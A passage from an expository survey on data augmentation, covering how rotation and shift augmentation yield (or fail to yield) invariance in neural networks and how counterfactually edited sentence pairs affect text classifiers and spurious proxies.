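Averaging a trained model over the group removes the variance term, so the augmented loss cannot increase. Lyle and colleagues prove that this also holds for every convex loss, and recommend group averaging at test time even for models trained with augmentation.

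Group averaging during training can make a network depend on the averaging. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, and averaged the outputs over a few random rotations. As training went on, the networks' loss measured without averaging rose.

Lyle and colleagues also compare the two methods using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit test error in terms of training error and how far training moves the model from a guess fixed in advance. Group averaging can reduce this distance because it merges functions that have the same average, whereas augmentation leaves it unchanged because every function remains available. Their experiment used 3D scans of household objects, stored as lists of points whose order is irrelevant. A fully connected network had a training error of 0.2% and a test error of 65%. A network built to be invariant to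 order had a training error of 24% and a test error of 24.5%, so it fit the training data less well but barely overfit. The experiment compares architectures, so it doesn't show how much training on reordered lists would reduce the overfitting.

### Linear models

Lyle and colleagues prove that augmentation produces an invariant model if the model is linear, the loss is strictly convex, the transformations act linearly on the inputs, and the inputs span the whole input space. Rotation acts linearly on an image because it only moves pixels around.

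The proof uses the fact that rotating an image changes a linear model's output exactly as rotating the weights the other way would. The augmented loss counts all orientations equally, so rotating the weights leaves it unchanged. If the best weights were asymmetric, their four rotated versions would all have the same lowest loss. But the loss is strictly convex, so averaging these versions would give an even lower loss, which is a contradiction. The best weights must therefore be symmetric, which is also why the two-pixel model ended at equal weights.

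Real datasets can fail the condition that the inputs span the space. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights on them. A linear model that starts with unequal random weights in the corners will keep them, however many rotated digits it trains on. It can be invariant on digits and still change its output when a picture that fills the frame is rotated.

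Duan and Montúfar extend the positive result to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Such a network still computes a linear function, but if one of its layers is narrow, it can represent only functions whose matrix has low rank. The network may be unable to represent the average of two such functions, so the argument from convexity fails.

When a linear network is trained with squared loss on every rotation of every image, the parts of the input-label relationship that depend on orientation cancel out. The best unrestricted linear function is then invariant, and so is its best low-rank approximation. The global optimum is therefore the same as for a network with invariance built in. The two networks also share their other critical points, where the gradient is zero and training could stall. These are all saddle points, so the loss still decreases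 in some direction. The result requires squared loss, the full group of transformations, training inputs that vary in every direction, transformations that preserve lengths, and a mild condition that rules out ties.

Duan and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network on 1,000 MNIST digits, which rotation turned into 4,000 images. Weights on pixels that the rotations interchange converged to nearly equal values. The asymmetric part of the weights grew at first and only later shrank towards zero, so a short training run could leave a model less symmetric than it would eventually become. Augmentation also needed four times as many images and about four times as many parameters as a network with invariance built in. Among the nonlinear networks they tried, the more expressive ones had more difficulty learning invariance from the data.

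### A symmetric loss with asymmetric solutions

Nonlinear networks can fail to become invariant even when the training set contains every transformed copy of each image. One example is a model with a single weight $w$ that outputs $\max(0,\, w(x_1-x_2))$, trained on the two-pixel image $(1,0)$ and its mirror image $(0,1)$, both with a target of 1. At $w=1$ it outputs 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, so its average squared loss is ½. At $w=-1$ the outputs swap and the loss is the same. The only invariant model of this form has $w=0$, and its loss is 1. The augmented loss is therefore the same for $w$ and $-w$, but neither of its minima is invariant. Gradient descent converges to $w=1$ from a positive starting weight and to $w=-1$ from a negative one.

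A larger network can fit both training images exactly and still be asymmetric elsewhere. For example, $\max(0,\,2x_1-1)+\max(0,\,x_2)$ outputs 1 for both images, but 3 for $(2,0)$ and 2 for $(0,2)$. The augmented loss does not penalize this solution.

The one-weight example also suggests a remedy, which is to average the predictions of many models. If the starting weight is as likely to be positive as negative, half of all training runs end with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of −1. The average prediction is then $\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$, which is invariant for every input, although no single model is. It also has a lower loss, ¼.

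Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that ensembles of infinitely wide networks become invariant when trained with squared loss on every transformed copy of each image. The ensemble's prediction is the average over all random initializations. In the infinite-width limit, this average is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend on a fixed measure of similarity between images. For a fully connected network, rotating two images together leaves their similarity unchanged. Rotating a new image therefore has the same effect as rotating the whole training set the other way, which only reorders the set because it already contains every rotation. The prediction stays the same, even for images unlike the training data.

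Nordenfors and Flinth (2024) show in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* that neither infinite width nor a complete set of copies at every step is necessary. Their theorem covers networks of ordinary size trained by stochastic gradient descent on randomly transformed examples. It mainly requires that rotation leave the distribution of starting weights unchanged, as it does for independent Gaussian weights, and that the architecture not favor an orientation. A convolutional filter whose shape changes when rotated violates the second condition. The proof uses the same reasoning as the one-weight example. If every set of starting weights is as likely as its rotated version, training on rotated data preserves that balance.

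The theorem also applies before training, when the networks have learned nothing, so an ensemble's symmetry is poor evidence about what its members learned. The individual members can be very asymmetric. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not depend on the grid's orientation. On inputs far outside the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy. The predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

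Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on MNIST and counted how many of each image's four orientations, including the upright one, got the same prediction as the upright image. The average was 3.97 on digits and 3.89 on grayscale CIFAR-10 photos, which the networks had never trained on. Violating the conditions by using asymmetric filters and ordinary random starts lowered the average slightly on digits, to 3.91, and somewhat more on the photos, to 3.66.

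Gerken and Kessel used the same count to compare augmentation with other methods, including canonicalization, in which a network first turns each image to a standard orientation. They trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 rotations.

| Method | Out of 4 | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
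| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalization | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

Built-in equivariance is exact for four rotations. Rotating a pixel grid by 45 degrees requires interpolation, which introduces small errors, and with these errors the ensemble does as well as the built-in method. But training 100 networks takes a lot of computation and gives only approximate invariance to four rotations. A group average over one network gives exact invariance and requires running that network four times. Ensembles make more sense when they are needed anyway, for instance to estimate uncertainty.

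### How many transformations are enough

Including four rotations is easy, but ten items have 3,628,800 orderings. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) prove in *Data Augmentation* that a small random subset of a group of transformations can give the same statistical benefit as the whole group, though generally not exact invariance.

They study classical estimators that fit $r$ coefficients, of which only $r_{\text{inv}}$ would remain free if the function had to be invariant. With $n$ examples and a random set $S$ of transformations, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

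$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n|S|},$$

leaving out factors for noise and scale. The first term is the error with the full group. The second is the cost of using only a subset, and it is no larger than the first once $|S|$ reaches $r/r_{\text{inv}}$.

For a linear function of ten numbers, $r$ is 10. Invariance to reordering makes all ten weights equal, so $r_{\text{inv}}$ is 1. About ten random orderings are enough, because the expression equals $11/n$ with one ordering, $2/n$ with ten and $1.1/n$ with a hundred, and using all 3.6 million would only lower it to $1/n$. If the designer draws one random set and reuses it for every function in the class, the number of orderings needed grows by a logarithmic factor.

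Exact invariance is much harder to achieve. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the class of functions is expressive enough, it requires averaging over the entire group. For example, a function might output 1 for an upright shoe and 0 for the other three orientations. Averaging it over two rotations gives outputs of ½, ½, 0 and 0 across the four orientations, and only averaging over all four rotations gives ¼ everywhere. A less expressive class may need fewer transformations. For linear functions of ten numbers, averaging over the ten cyclic shifts is enough to make all the weights equal, so the result is invariant to every reordering of the numbers.

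These results rely on the fact that, for these estimators, fitting augmented data gives exactly the same function as fitting the original data and then averaging over $S$, which isn't true of neural networks. Even in this simple setting, the error rate stops improving well before the model is exactly invariant, so good test accuracy can't establish exact invariance. The remaining asymmetry may be negligible on average and still matter if someone can search through the orderings for the one with the highest score.

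### Trained invariance on unfamiliar images

Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on either MNIST or FashionMNIST, with 90-degree rotations as augmentation, and measured how much the outputs varied across the four rotations of each test image. The variation was low for images from the dataset used in training. But as the MNIST network's outputs became more consistent across rotated digits, they became less consistent across rotated clothes. Results on the unfamiliar dataset also differed much more between training runs. An untrained network gives similar outputs for everything, so some of the increase in variation may only reflect the network becoming more responsive to its input.

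*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) examines how augmented networks achieve invariance. The researchers trained five-layer fully connected networks on rotated digits, leaving out the 9. All the networks used augmentation. Some also had invariance built in through shared weights, and others had a penalty on differences between the raw class scores for an image and its rotated copy. The researchers measured these score differences and compared saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a decision. They first turned the maps back to a common orientation, so an invariant network would have a similarity of 1.

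| Network | Accuracy | Score difference | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Augmentation alone was almost as accurate as built-in invariance, but the network relied on different parts of a digit depending on its orientation. Rotated versions of one digit could also be far apart in the network's last hidden layer while remaining in the region for the correct class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate features for each orientation. The large score difference somewhat exaggerates the problem, since two sets of scores can differ a lot while both give the correct class a probability near 1. The classification loss does little to make them equal.

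The digits were then blended gradually into FashionMNIST pictures. The invariance of the network trained only with augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a little blending. Built-in invariance and the penalty both kept the difference between predictions low under heavy blending.

Compared with augmentation alone, the penalty lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on rotated digits and by 3.1 points in a similar experiment with shifted digits. Moskalev and colleagues found that it made the networks less sensitive to every change in the input, including changes unrelated to rotation. A network that uses little of its input is invariant to rotation, but not in a useful way. This also makes the penalty's good results on blended images less impressive.

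Small shifts can change the predictions of much larger networks. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. The networks' architecture and training were both supposed to make them handle shifts. Azulay and Weiss shifted images by one pixel, a change people can't see. In one test, they cropped a photo as training software does and moved the crop, which changed the top prediction between 5% and 14% of the time in versions of three common architectures, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. In another, they placed a shrunken photo in a black frame and moved it, which changed the prediction between 11% and 29% of the time.

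Trained networks fail to be exactly invariant to shifts partly because of their architecture. Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting an image should shift the features, and summing the features over the whole image should cancel the shift. But most networks save computation by keeping only every second position at several layers. A filter that responds only when an object part is exactly centered may then respond to a part on an even pixel but not to it on an odd one. In InceptionResNetV2, these layers together reduce resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only about one in 3,600 shifts.

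Azulay and Weiss argue that augmentation fails because training photos are far from a random sample of possible images, so the networks learn invariance only for images very similar to typical training photos. The higher failure rate with black frames fits this explanation, but it could also arise because shrinking a photo makes it harder to recognize, and a less confident network switches its answer more easily. However, the average change in the top class's probability also rose, so near-ties between classes probably don't fully explain the higher failure rate. More augmentation, or blurring the features before dropping positions, helped only partly.

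*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder result. It compares ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits with networks that have equivariance to 45-degree rotations built in. Both kinds had accuracy above 98%. The paper also measures how far apart an image's rotated versions are in a late layer, relative to the typical distance between different images. On unfamiliar images, the augmented networks' features varied much less with rotation than those of untrained networks, and only slightly more than those of the networks with built-in equivariance.

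### Why the experiments differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured invariance. Lyle and colleagues used the raw variance of the outputs, and Moskalev and colleagues used raw scores in one of their measures. If training doubles all of a network's outputs, their variance quadruples even though the network's relative sensitivity to rotation is unchanged. Kvinge and colleagues removed this effect by dividing by the typical distance between images, but their results still depended on the measure. When they replaced distance with the angle between feature vectors, the augmented networks looked more invariant on rotated digits than the networks designed to be invariant. At the final output, untrained networks appeared the most invariant on unfamiliar images, probably because they give nearly the same output for any input.

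The predicted class is a less sensitive measure of invariance than the scores behind it. In Gerken and Kessel's test on unfamiliar digits, a single augmented network averaged 3.41 out of 4, which means that rotated copies got the same label as the upright image about 80% of the time. Even when the labels matched, the scores may have differed considerably.

Architecture probably matters too. Lyle et al. and Moskalev et al. used fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every pixel, including pixels that digits rarely reach. Convolutional networks reuse the same filters across the image, so what they learn from digits is more likely to apply elsewhere. None of the experiments varied the architecture and the measure separately, so how much each contributes is unclear.

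The results suggest that the invariance a single network learns from augmentation carries over partly to unfamiliar images. Transforming an image often leaves the predicted label unchanged but alters the scores and the reasons behind the label. When exact invariance matters and the group of transformations is small, a designer has little reason to rely on augmentation alone.

### What changes inside the network

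An architecture with built-in equivariance typically preserves information about orientation through its layers and discards it at the end. Kvinge and colleagues looked for signs that ordinary networks learn to do the same from augmented data and found none. Rotating the input did not simply rotate the features in the intermediate layers, and training did not bring those layers closer to this behavior. The invariance appeared only in the last layers.

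Augmentation also changes the network's earlier features. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of augmentation, then compared their features for 10,000 unaltered test images. Stronger augmentation moved the features steadily further from those of a network trained without it, and different kinds of augmentation moved them in different directions.

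Weak augmentation had a less distinctive effect. When noise was added to a square patch of the image, the change in features clearly exceeded the difference between two random starts only once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.2. He and colleagues did not test whether the features became invariant, and they could change a lot with or without becoming so.

A loss that compares features directly makes them invariant more reliably. Kvinge and colleagues measured how much reflecting a photo changed the features of four networks with similar architectures. SimCLR was the most invariant. Its training explicitly pulls together the features of differently altered copies of the same photo, including reflected ones.

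### When the data lack the symmetry

Duan and Montúfar, like Moskalev and colleagues, exclude the digit 9 from their data because it looks like a rotated 6. If the two shapes were exact rotations of each other and equally common, the augmented data would contain identical images with both labels. Any classifier would then misclassify about half of the sixes and nines, or about 10% of all digits. More data would not help, because the error comes from assuming that rotation preserves the label.

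Rotation can also turn a common kind of image into a rare one without changing its label, as when it turns a dog upside down. Suppose the model from earlier, with a loss of 4 on one orientation, has that loss on upside-down photos. If every real photo is upright, the model's true loss is 0, but its augmented loss is 1. The variance result no longer applies, because the augmented loss is now averaged over a distribution in which a quarter of dogs are upside down. Training on that distribution may be worthwhile if the model will eventually encounter rotated photos. Otherwise it uses some of the model's capacity and discards orientation as a clue.

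A more invariant model can be less accurate, even on data with no preferred orientation. Kvinge and colleagues trained four kinds of network to classify ships in overhead images, where a ship can point in any direction. Features were more invariant to rotation in networks that started from random weights than in networks that started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose photos are mostly upright. But the networks pretrained on ImageNet were slightly more accurate.

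## Editing sentences to flip their labels: counterfactual pairs in text classification

Noise and rotation are meant to preserve the correct label, so training on the altered copies pushes a model to ignore whatever changed. An editor can instead change a sentence just enough to flip its correct label. The original and edited sentences form a counterfactual pair: they differ in one chosen respect, and their different labels show that this difference matters. Everything the editor left alone now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label on its own. In a linear model, this removes proxies completely, including ones nobody had noticed. But it also removes any relevant feature the editors did not change, and real editors tend to repeat a few kinds of change. Researchers have since used similar pairs to train models that score answers, and negated statements to study how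 language models learn facts.

### How people edited reviews and inference examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 movie reviews, half positive and half negative. The workers had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One turned a complaint about a sports movie into praise by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and raising the rating from 3 out of 10 to 8. Others inserted a negative adjective or put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so there were usually several ways to flip a label.

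The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise describes students in a lecture hall, the hypothesis that they are indoors is an entailment. A worker turned this example into a contradiction by putting the students on a soccer field. For each of the two other labels, workers wrote one version that changed only the hypothesis and one that changed only the premise, so each original example gained four edited versions.

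### Accuracy on original and edited text

The table shows how accurately a support vector machine (SVM) and BERT classify reviews. The SVM here is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and BERT is a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
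| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, partly because its weights linked "horror" to negative reviews and "romantic" to positive ones, although both words describe a genre. Workers had no reason to change the genre when they flipped a review's label, so in the combined data "horror" appeared under both labels and stopped predicting the label. BERT lost much less accuracy on edited reviews, perhaps because its pretraining text included many cases where such associations fail.

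A model may score well on edited reviews only because it has learned how these workers edit, so text from other sources is a better test. BERT trained on the combined data scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on the same number of original reviews.

These gains are also evidence against the possibility that a flexible classifier kept using genre by recognizing edited reviews and reversing the genre rule for them. This is plausible, since BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But such a classifier would treat ordinary Amazon reviews much as before, so it would be unlikely to improve on them.

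On natural language inference, BERT trained on 1,670 original examples scored 72.2% on originals and 39.7% on examples with an edited premise. Training on half a million originals raised the scores to 90.4% and 54.3%. Adding edited examples to the original 1,670, for 8,300 in total, gave 73.5% on originals and 64.6% on examples with an edited premise.

The pairs were particularly effective against one known proxy, the wording of the hypothesis. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, but one trained on the full original dataset reached 69% accuracy, because people who write contradictions tend to use words like "nobody". In the combined data, three of the five versions of each example share a hypothesis but each have a different label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on these data scored 44% on original examples. When trained on the edits alone,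 it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

But learning from one kind of edit had already failed to help with the other. BERT trained on edited premises scored 50.1% on edited hypotheses, compared with 59.5% after training on half as many original examples.

### Whether people edit the right words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the edited words are the ones that determine the label. They start from a regression in which a relevant feature causes the label, and an irrelevant one is correlated with it through a common cause. If the relevant feature is measured exactly, the irrelevant one gets no weight. Noise in the relevant feature shifts weight to the irrelevant one, for the same reason as in the earlier regression example.

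The researchers inferred that replacing relevant words in the training data with random ones should make a text classifier rely more on irrelevant words, and that this should hurt its performance most on text from other sources. Replacing irrelevant words should do less damage on that text, and might even help.

An SVM trained on movie reviews roughly matched the prediction. Replacing all the words that workers had edited lowered its accuracy by about 11 percentage points on movie reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on movie reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT matched the prediction only in relative terms, losing 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were replaced and 13.6 when the others were. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used automatic methods to choose the important words.

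Automatic rewriting also did poorly. BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews with training data from four programs designed to reverse a text's sentiment, compared with 83.3% with human edits and 80.0% with the same amount of unedited data.

The noise tests are good evidence that people edit words whose connection to the label holds elsewhere, but they do not show that people edit all such words.

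### Complete and incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to show why the coverage of the edits matters. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The relevant features $x_r$ have mean $y\mu_r$, the proxies $x_s$ have mean $y\mu_s$, and each feature varies independently around its mean with variance 1. In new data, the relevant features keep their relationship to the label, but the proxies may not.

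With unlimited data and $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$, least squares gives the weights

$$w = (I + \mu\mu^\top)^{-1}\mu = \frac{\mu}{1+\|\mu\|^2}.$$

If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, this is $(\mu_r/3,\ \mu_s/3)$. The regression cannot distinguish relevant features from proxies, because they play the same role in the data.

Now suppose an editor flips the label of every example. A complete edit adds $-2y\mu_r$ to the relevant features, which moves them to where the other class is centered, and does not change the proxies. Each value of $x_s$ then occurs once with each label. The proxies are no longer correlated with the label or the relevant features, and least squares gives $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$, the same weights it would give without the proxies.

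This is stronger than adding noise to a proxy, which leaves some weight on it at any finite noise level. It also works without anyone knowing what the proxies are, but it requires as many edited examples as originals. If a fraction $p$ of the data is edited, the covariance between proxy and label is $(1-2p)\mu_s$. When Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 originals, $p$ was about 8%, which would leave 84% of the covariance. The SVM scored 76.2% on edited reviews, compared with 87.3% when it was trained on a much smaller dataset with equal numbers of original and edited reviews.

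If the editor instead changes only some of the relevant features, the rest occur once with each label, just like the proxies, so least squares gives them zero weight too. Joshi and He's example is a premise about two children eating pizza. If an editor flips the label by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, a model can fit the pair using only the verb. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children", which a model trained on ordinary data might have detected.

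Whether incomplete edits are worse than no edits depends on how much they miss. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the ideal model $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$, on test data where the proxies have become unrelated to the label. Without edits this error is 1/6. Let $q$ be the share of $\|\mu_r\|^2$ that belongs to the edited features. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if

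$$q < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

This threshold seems to be too high. The proof in their appendix uses $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{q}{1+q} - q$ as the error after incomplete edits, which leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited relevant features. They are correlated in the test data because both depend on the label. Including the correlation gives

$$\text{error} = \frac{1-q}{2(1+q)},$$

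which equals 1/6 at $q = 0.5$. Edits that cover 60% of the relevant signal therefore reduce the error, to 0.125, although the published proposition implies that they increase it. The qualitative point survives, since edits that cover only a quarter of the signal raise the error to 0.30.

The threshold also depends on how strong the proxies are. If $\|\mu_s\|^2 = s$, the same calculation gives an error of $s/(2(2+s))$ without edits, and incomplete edits help only if

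$$q > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Edits need to cover only a fifth of the relevant signal when proxies are strong ($s = 4$), but four fifths when they are weak ($s = 1/4$). Incomplete edits are therefore most useful where plain training would do very badly, and can easily do harm where it would have done fairly well.

### Transfer between types of edit

Joshi and He looked for the same problem in real classifiers. They sorted the inference edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions that all used one type of edit. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 unedited examples. The columns in this table are the types of edit in the test sets, which also include the original examples.

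| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Of the 15 cases where the training and test edits differed in type, 11 scored below the unedited baseline. The negation test has only 80 examples, so its figures are uncertain, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on it. Phrase changes transferred best, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with the others.

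This resembles the linear model, where unedited features lose their weight. It also resembles ordinary overfitting to a small dataset, and a larger experiment suggests that the proportion of edits matters a lot. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, training on insertions gave 77.3% on negation, the same as training on unedited data. The benefit on insertions shrank to less than one percentage point.

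Transfer was better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with word swaps raised accuracy on word swaps from 65.8% to 77.4%, and on quantifier changes from 61.0% to 70.8%. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation but slightly lowered it on word swaps.

Edits seem to help more when they are varied. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from many kinds of text, rose as they included more types of edit. Collecting more edits was less useful. From around 2,000 examples, training on unedited data gave higher accuracy, presumably because workers kept making the same kinds of edit, while each new unedited example could add something different.

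### Comparison with ordinary data

Whether pairs are worth collecting depends on what else the same money would buy. In Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, RoBERTa trained on 8,300 original and edited inference examples did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary ones. It did do better than RoBERTa trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped, but new examples would have helped as much. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary one. Huang, Liu and Bowman conclude that if editing an example takes as long as writing one, edits collected this way have no obvious value as training data.

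This null result conflicts with the gains on reviews, where the comparison also used equal amounts of data. The difference may come from how much an edit has to change. Making a long negative review positive usually means changing most of its opinions, so the edits cover much of the relevant signal. Changing one word is often enough to turn an entailment into a contradiction, which leaves every other relevant word untouched. Pretraining may also matter, because edits that make relevant features look irrelevant can do more harm to a model that has already learned those features. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, training on pairs gave BERT about the same accuracy on MNLI as training on ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), but it gave RoBERTa lower accuracy (70.0% and 73.8%).

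### Proxies that editors introduce

An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not". If many workers do this, negation becomes a better predictor of contradiction than it was in the original data, even though the edits were supposed to remove such shortcuts.

Joshi and He found that, among hypotheses with a negation word, the share labeled as contradictions was higher once the edited examples were included. They tested the effect on MNLI examples in which the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. RoBERTa trained on the pairs scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data. On another test, which appends the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the scores were 49.6% and 57.5%. Huang and colleagues also used this test and found that adding thousands of correctly labeled edits to the 1,700 original training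 examples made models do worse on it.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and word overlap. When more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis also appear in the premise, entailment is the correct label more often in the edited data than in the original data. It is unclear whether this made the models worse. On a test designed to expose the overlap shortcut, models scored below 10% on the examples that were not entailments, whether or not their training data included the edits.

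### Removing a proxy without teaching the intended feature

A model can also stop relying on a proxy without learning the intended feature. In *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) studied this with artificial data so that they would know exactly which features were present.

Each input was a sequence of ten numbers, and the intended feature determined its label. The researchers tried four versions of this feature, the easiest being whether the number 1 appeared and the hardest whether any two neighboring numbers were equal. The proxy was whether the number 2 appeared. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, the proxy was present exactly when the intended feature was, so it predicted every label. The researchers then added varying numbers of examples that distinguished the two features and trained a small recurrent network, which reads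 a sequence one item at a time. The test sequences used numbers that had not appeared in training.

With the easy feature, the network learned the right rule even when only one training sequence contained the 2 alone for every 10,000 that contained both features. With the hard feature, it stopped responding to the 2 but still made little use of repeated numbers, even when sequences with the 2 alone were as common as sequences with both. It learned the right rule only when training also included many sequences with a repeated number and no 2.

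Training examples can separate the two features by including a 2 without a repeated number, labeled 0, or a repeated number without a 2, labeled 1. The second kind matters because the first shows only that a 2 isn't sufficient for a label of 1, not that it is unnecessary. A network could answer 1 only when it finds both a 2 and a repeated number. This rule would fit the initial data and every example of the first kind perfectly, but it would fail whenever a repeated number appears without a 2. In the experiment with the hard feature, when training included at most ten sequences with a repeated number and no 2, adding more sequences with a 2 and no repeated number never improved accuracy on the second kind.

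Small amounts of augmentation could also replace one bad rule with another. Adding up to about 2,000 sequences (roughly 1% of the data) that had the intended feature but no 2 made the network more likely to answer 1 whenever the 2 was missing. Accuracy improved on sequences like those added but stagnated or fell on some of the others. A test using only the added kind would have suggested that augmentation was working.

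Jha and colleagues note that most applied work adds only examples in which the proxy is present and the intended feature is absent, because these are easy to generate from templates. Editing both classes avoids that problem. A positive review of a romance becomes a negative one, and a negative review with no romance becomes a positive one that still has none, so romance is neither sufficient nor necessary for a positive label. Whether the classifier then learns sentiment still depends on how hard sentiment is to extract, and large pretrained models have a big advantage over a small network trained from scratch.

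### Edits written by language models

Language models now make edits easy to produce. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues used GPT-2 to rewrite movie-review sentences more freely, keeping their main topics but reversing the sentiment. RoBERTa was more accurate on most tests from other sources when trained on these rewrites than when trained on minimal edits by people, which fits Joshi and He's finding about variety.

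Newer models still make some of the crowd workers' mistakes. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit inference examples and sentences about various topics in six languages. The models sometimes returned the text unchanged, and often just added "not". In English, between 43% and 51% of the inference edits changed the prediction of the classifier they were meant to fool. The topic edits changed it about 90% of the time, but many left the true topic the same, so the new labels were wrong. Training a multilingual version of BERT on inference edits in all six languages raised its accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in English and lowered it by 1 to 4 in Swahili.

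Better quality control seems to help. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise each edit repeatedly in response to feedback, and reports that training on the results substantially improves accuracy and robustness. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searched for phrases that predict a label suspiciously well. In the original inference data, for example, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises to change the correct label, leaving the hypotheses unchanged, and a panel of AI judges had to approve each edit unanimously before it went into the data. After training on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary examples, a small classifier labeled both members correctly in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary examples was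 88.4%, about one point lower than before. The test pairs came from the same pipeline and targeted the same sort of phrases, so the result shows that the classifier learned to handle this type of edit, as Joshi and He's experiments had already given strong reason to expect.

In these studies a large model writes the edits and a much smaller one learns from them. There is less evidence on what large models learn from such training. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) provides the closest evidence, from a related task in which language models work out how a program's result would differ if something in it had been different. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers improved performance, but not on unfamiliar code structures or similar math problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers improved performance on those too. The task doesn't involve edited pairs, but the results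 suggest that transfer depends on the training method as well as the examples.

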